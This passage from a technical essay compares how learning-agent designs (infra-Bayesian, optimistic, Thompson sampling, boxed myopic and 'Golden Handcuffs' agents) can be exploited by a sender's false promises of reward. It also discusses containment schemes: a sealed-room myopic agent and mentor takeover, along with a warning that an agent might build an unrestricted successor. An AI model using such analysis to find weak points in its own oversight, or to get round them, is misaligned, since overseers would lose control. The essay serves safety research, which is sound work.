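Kosoy proved a broader result, that every class of *communicating infra-POMDPs* with finitely many states is learnable. An infra-POMDP is a law about an environment with hidden states, and it is communicating if the learner can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever the adversary does within the law. As with ordinary hypotheses, if a countable class is learnable, the infra-Bayes-optimal policies for any full-support prior learn it.

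### Why a law can rule out a bad habit

The earlier sequence, with 1s at the positions not divisible by a square, shows the benefit of laws. A learner with ordinary finite-state hypotheses could play Y forever on it and still have low regret.

We can now add the law that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, while the rest can be anything. In the Morse-code example, each 1 observed causes a loss of 10, and each play of Y causes a loss of 1. If the learner always plays X, the adversary can cause a loss of at most 6.67 per turn, by showing 1s at the remaining two thirds of the positions. The square-free sequence has 1s at only 61% of positions, but a learner that keeps playing Y on it loses 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 per turn, which is 0.41 more than the worst case for always playing X. A policy with low regret against the law therefore can't keep playing Y on this sequence, even though the law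 describes the sequence only in part.

This fails if the laws are too loose. Suppose all of them are infra-bandits, and the learner plays Y as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. An adversary with enough control to keep the observations alternating could instead make almost all of them 1, causing a loss of nearly 10 per turn. Alternation causes a loss of only 5 per turn, or 6 if the learner plays Y. The adversary would therefore never choose alternation, so playing Y in response to it doesn't raise the worst-case loss, and the learner can keep doing it.

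### Why the Morse code still works

Matolcsi finds that an infra-Bayesian learner can fall for the Morse code for the same reason. Suppose it has two laws, and the *ignorance law*, which allows any observations, has nearly all the prior weight. Under the other, the *promise-keeping law*, the message appears and the 0s follow if the learner complies.

1. Under the ignorance law, the worst case is a 1 on every turn, for a loss of 10 per turn if the learner plays X.
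2. The message arrives. If about half its bits are 0s, the learner loses about 5 per turn, or 6 if it also plays Y.
3. This is better than the worst case, so the ignorance law gives the learner no reason to avoid Y. The policy "play Y if this message appears, and otherwise X" still has a worst-case loss of 10.
4. Under the promise-keeping law, the same policy earns the reward. The learner therefore complies if the reward, supposing that it is certain to come, is worth the sacrifice.

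This argument doesn't use the prior weight of the promise-keeping law. The learner acts as if it were certain of the promise, even if it started with odds of a billion to one against it. A Bayesian learner, by contrast, needs a longer message the less likely it first thought the promise was.

The infra-Bayesian update rule leads to the same result. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* explains, the rule keeps the value of histories that didn't occur by adding it to a constant called the offset. The first 0 in the message rules out the environment that shows only 1s, whose loss of 10 per turn then goes into the offset. The environment that sends the message causes a loss of at most 6. The higher of the two losses is 10 whichever action the learner takes, so the ignorance law doesn't affect the choice.

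We can extend this to the doubling promises by replacing the single promise-keeping law with one law for each promise that might be the first true one, each with half the weight of the law before it. The ignorance law again drops out of the calculation, leaving the Bayesian calculation with a trust of one half. With γ = 0.999, the learner spends 87% of its discounted life on Y, just as the Bayesian learner did. The always-lying environment obeys the ignorance law, so this learner does have a true hypothesis. Its regret against that hypothesis is zero, because the law guaranteed only that it would lose no more than 10 per turn, and it did no worse than that.

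A tighter law would protect the learner. Under a *quota law*, for example, at least 50 of every 100 observations are 0s, so the worst case for a learner that always plays X is a loss of 5 per turn. If the learner keeps playing X during a message with exactly 50% 0s, it has the same loss, and obeying the message raises the loss to 6. If the quota law has nearly all the prior weight and the promise-keeping law has one part in a million, the learner refuses, because it multiplies the possible reward by only a millionth. A longer message doesn't change this, because the quota law gives no probabilities for individual bits and so, unlike the fair-coin hypothesis, loses no weight as they arrive.

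The quota has to be close to the truth, though. If more than 60% of the message's bits are 0s, the learner loses less than 4 per turn from the observations and less than 5 with Y added, so obeying no longer makes the worst case worse. Matolcsi also doubts that laws of this kind can cover everything that might go well for a learner. A law has to count over a fixed period, so an environment with ever longer runs of 0s and 1s eventually breaks every such law. A limit on the total discounted loss would avoid this problem, but it would depend on γ, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow.

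The quota law can also make the learner miss a real reward. If compliance and reward are equally long and both short, the learner will try complying only if it gives the promise-keeping law at least about a tenth of the weight. Otherwise it refuses, and an honest sender never gets to show that it keeps its promises. Matolcsi suggests that a prior favouring simple laws might prevent the deception, but notes that a similar prior might also protect an ordinary Bayesian learner.

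### Newer regret bounds

Learnability describes only the limit as γ approaches 1. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives bounds on regret for a fixed number of rounds T. On each round, the learner chooses an arm and the adversary chooses a distribution from the set that the true law gives for that arm. The learner's regret is T·V minus the expected total reward it receives, where V is the highest expected reward per round it could guarantee if it knew the law. For some classes resembling linear bandits, the bound grows in proportion to √T.

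Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to a general class of hypotheses that allow a set of distributions, which they call *robust* models. They also apply it to episodes of several steps, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Over T episodes, the regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors, while the previous bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, the new bound on average regret per episode is roughly proportional to 1/1,000, and the previous one to 1/100. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

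*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies efficiency. It considers laws made up of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the average outcome. A simplified version of the learner plays one arm for a long block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If this average doesn't fit its current estimate of the law, the learner enlarges the set of outcomes it considers possible. It then chooses the arm with the best worst case under the new estimate. This version has regret of order T^(2/3), and a refined version achieves order √T in polynomial time. Several small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so the result probably can't be extended much.

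None of these three works discusses promises. Their laws restrict every round or episode in the same way, so the laws can't express a promise that a sacrifice in this round will bring a reward a thousand rounds later. A learner limited to such laws has no reason to accept that promise. It may also refuse an honest sender forever and incur no regret, because V includes only what the law guarantees, and the law contains nothing about the sender.

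### What the 2026 experiments tested

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports experiments with the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. The implementation handles only problems without states, in which a choice doesn't affect the situation the learner faces next. When the researchers gave the learner a single ordinary prior, its choices exactly matched a Bayesian learner's in four two-armed bandit problems.

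In the second experiment, an unknown mechanism resets the chance of a reward on every turn, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian learner always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and it doesn't switch even if arm 1 keeps giving more. Its average reward per turn can fall at most 0.3 short of the better arm's, whereas a learner that settles on arm 1 can fall 0.5 short. The comparison somewhat favors the new design, because each Bayesian learner was certain of one extreme case. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, as the researchers acknowledge.

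Another experiment uses Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on a prediction of the learner's choice. The learner can take one box, which holds $10 if the predictor expected it to take only that box and is otherwise empty, or take both that box and another containing $1. The learner knows how accurate the predictor is and follows the best policy, taking one box whenever the accuracy is above 55%. This would help against a sender that predicts how the learner will respond, but the learner has to know beforehand how the sender's behaviour depends on the learner's policy.

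In the last experiment, one arm pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the learner doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is a trap because it also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian learners start with the probability shown for the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian learner doesn't assign one and prepares for the worse possibility.

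| Share of worlds that are risky | Learner | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% risky | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian learner does much better than a Bayesian learner with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian learner with the right prior. A learner would have a regret of 39.6 if it played the poorer arm 99 times, losing 0.4 each time.

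The bird that stayed on Lever 1 for fear of losing all its food is in this position. The Bayesian bird stayed only if it gave the threat a probability above two thirds. A bird whose law allows Lever 2 to be either harmless or fatal, without giving probabilities, stays however unlikely the threat is. Such a learner may resist promises better than a Bayesian one, but threats work on it more easily. The experiments don't test promises. Testing them would require a learner that plans over several steps.

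### Optimistic agents

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, take the opposite approach. Their learner considers a finite class of deterministic environments and assigns them no probabilities. It picks the environment in which it could earn the most and follows the best policy for it until an observation contradicts that environment, then moves to the most favourable one that remains. They prove that if the true environment is in the class, the learner acts optimally from some point on. Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so the number of contradictions is finite. If the chosen environment is never contradicted, the learner receives the reward that environment predicts, which is at least as much as the best policy would earn in the true environment.

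Sunehag and Hutter don't discuss promises, but their learner would be a very easy target. Suppose it knows that a sender will make 12 doubling promises and that each may be true or false. This gives 4,096 possible environments, including the true one, in which every promise is false. The learner starts by assuming that all 12 are true. When the first promise fails, it assumes that the other 11 are true, and so on. With γ = 0.999, it accepts all 12 and plays Y until turn 4,095. After that it plays X forever, as the theorem guarantees. The turns spent playing Y make up 98% of its discounted life, compared with 87% for the Bayesian learner with a trust of one half.

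They also bound the number of turns on which the learner does noticeably worse than the best policy. If "noticeably" means by more than 5% of the highest possible value, each contradiction can cause about 3,000 such turns at this discount factor. Multiplying by the size of the class gives a bound of 12 million turns, compared with the learner's effective horizon of 1,000 turns.

In the version for stochastic environments, the learner drops a hypothesis once the probability it gave to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability that any hypothesis gave. The learner may believe the same sender many times before this happens. If z is one in a million, the hypothesis that the sender keeps each promise with probability one half remains until the 20th broken promise, so a learner facing short offers of equal length accepts 20 of them. But if an offer is true, the optimistic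 learner accepts it immediately and misses nothing.

### Thompson sampling

A learner that uses *Thompson sampling* draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its posterior, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for one effective horizon before drawing again. Leike and co-authors proved in 2016 that the expected gap between this learner's future reward and the best possible from the same point shrinks to zero over time if the hypothesis class is countable and contains the true environment.

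Their work doesn't concern promises either. If the learner believes a promise with probability p, the rule makes it comply with probability of about p. Suppose the learner gives each doubling promise an independent one-half chance of being true, and γ is 0.999. Facing a constant liar, it then spends an average of 48% of its discounted life on Y, compared with 87% for the Bayes-optimal learner. It starts to comply with about half the promises. If complying takes longer than the time to the next draw, the learner often stops partway because it has drawn a hypothesis under which the promise is false.

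Thompson sampling makes a bigger difference when a promise offers an enormous reward with a tiny probability. With γ = 0.999 and a trust of one in 1,000, a Bayes-optimal learner always gives up a reward of 1 for a promised permanent gain of 10 per turn. A Thompson sampler gives up the 1 only if it draws the hypothesis in which the promise is true, which happens about once in 1,000 draws, however large the promised reward is. But if the promise is true, the Thompson sampler would need about a million turns on average to find out, or 1,000 effective horizons.

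A Thompson sampler does badly with an honest sender even at moderate trust. In the earlier example of the honest sender and its lying twin, where compliance and reward each last one effective horizon, a Thompson sampler with a trust of one half has an expected regret of 0.32 if the sender lies and 0.85 if it is honest. Always complying gives 0.63 and 0, respectively. The trap experiment also shows that random sampling doesn't correct a bad prior. The Thompson sampler with the wrong prior had a catastrophe in almost as many runs as the ordinary Bayesian learner.

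### Boxed myopic agents

A learner that gives no weight to reward in the distant future can't be tempted by promises of it. In 2020, Michael Cohen and co-authors described a *boxed myopic agent*, which acts in episodes of fixed length and maximizes only the current episode's reward. A human operator stays with it in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. The design is meant to remove any reason for the agent to gain influence over the outside world. Cohen and co-authors prove that the agent eventually has no such reason, under an assumption about how much memory different models of the world require.

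The same limit would protect the agent against long promises. Suppose an episode lasts 100 turns without discounting, and the doubling promises begin with the first episode. With a trust of one half, the agent accepts the promises at turns 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and plays Y for 63 turns. The next promise, at turn 64, would pay out only after the episode ends, so it is worth nothing to the agent even if it is certainly true. Every later promise is longer, so the sender gets only these 63 turns.

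A sender could instead start again with short promises in each episode. The agent's resistance would then depend on its prior, as it did for the ordinary Bayesian learner, because myopia reduces the value of a promise without reducing the agent's trust in it. Myopia also has a drawback, since the agent refuses every true promise whose reward comes after the current episode, however large the reward is.

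### Golden Handcuffs

Other designs rely on outside help. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes Mentee, a Bayesian learner that leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. Mentee therefore doesn't have to take random risks to explore, and it learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor if its effective horizon stays bounded. But when it isn't exploring, it still maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs, so a false promise works on it as it does on an ordinary Bayesian learner.

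*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) adds a reason for the learner to refuse promises of future reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior includes environments with rewards as low as −L, where L is large. A learner that has been earning close to 1 therefore believes it could lose a great deal by trying something new, and could gain only a little. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times to explore, but they do so less often as time passes.

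Ebtekar and Cohen don't mention promises, but the handcuffs can be applied to them. Suppose L is 99, and a learner that expects 0.9 per turn has a trust of one half in a promise to raise this permanently to 1. Its expected gain from complying is 0.05 per turn, which even a one in 2,000 chance of receiving −99 forever would cancel. A learner that expects only 0.1 per turn has more to gain, and the chance would have to be about one in 220 to deter it, so the handcuffs restrain a learner less when it has been doing badly.

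Their first theorem is about capability. It assumes that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses and never gives a negative reward. Under these assumptions, the learner's expected future reward is close to or higher than its best mentor's on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T turns. The share of turns that mentors control goes to zero slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the theorem's schedule, exploring mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million turns and 26% after a billion.

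The second theorem is about safety and requires a prior over all computable environments. Let E be an event that a computer program can recognize from the history, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the learner never brings about E by its own choice until a mentor has done so.

The proof relies on a short program that can detect when E first happens. A slightly longer program reproduces everything the learner has seen until that moment, then gives a reward of −L forever. This second program is consistent with all the learner's past observations, so it keeps a weight of about 2^(−K). If L is large enough, this possibility alone brings the expected value of causing E below −1, so the learner avoids causing E.

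We can take E to be the act of complying with a promise. If the mentors always refuse, a learner with a large enough L refuses too, even if its prior would otherwise make it very gullible. It also refuses to obey threats, since the theorem applies to an action whatever the reason for it. The argument concerns only the learner's own expectations, so unlike the capability theorem, it doesn't need the true environment to be in the hypothesis class.

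If L is 1,024 times the required minimum, the same theorem prevents the learner from complying until mentors have done so at least 37 times. The learner therefore misses true rewards that its mentors don't pursue, and Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it can't tell good novelty from bad. If the mentors fall for false promises, neither theorem stops the learner from copying them.

The size of L is the main difficulty. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an L of at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, even if C is zero. But the bound on the number of turns in which the learner hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L. For a true environment with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and γ = 0.999, the bound allows about 10³⁵ such turns. The safety guarantee may therefore leave the mentor in charge for any practical length of time. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether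 a useful compromise exists. Their learner isn't computable, and they warn that it might build a successor without the same restrictions.

The following table compares the five designs.

| Design | Response to a false promise | Loss if the promise is true | What its designers and others have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian learner | Refuses if a well-fitting law makes compliance harmful in the worst case; may otherwise comply repeatedly | Misses the reward if it refuses | Regret goes to zero against every law in a learnable class; √T regret for linear robust bandits |
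| Optimistic agent | Accepts every worthwhile promise until the evidence rules it out | None | Eventually optimal if the true environment is in a finite deterministic class |
| Thompson sampling | Complies about as often as it believes the promise | Often misses the reward or breaks off early | Expected reward approaches the best possible if the true environment is in a countable class |
| Boxed myopic agent | Refuses if the reward comes after the episode; otherwise depends on the prior | Misses every reward after the episode | Eventually has no reason to influence the outside world, under an assumption about memory |
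| Golden Handcuffs | Refuses until mentors have complied often enough, if L is large enough | Misses rewards that the mentors don't pursue | Nearly matches its best mentor on most turns; never causes a simple event before a mentor does |
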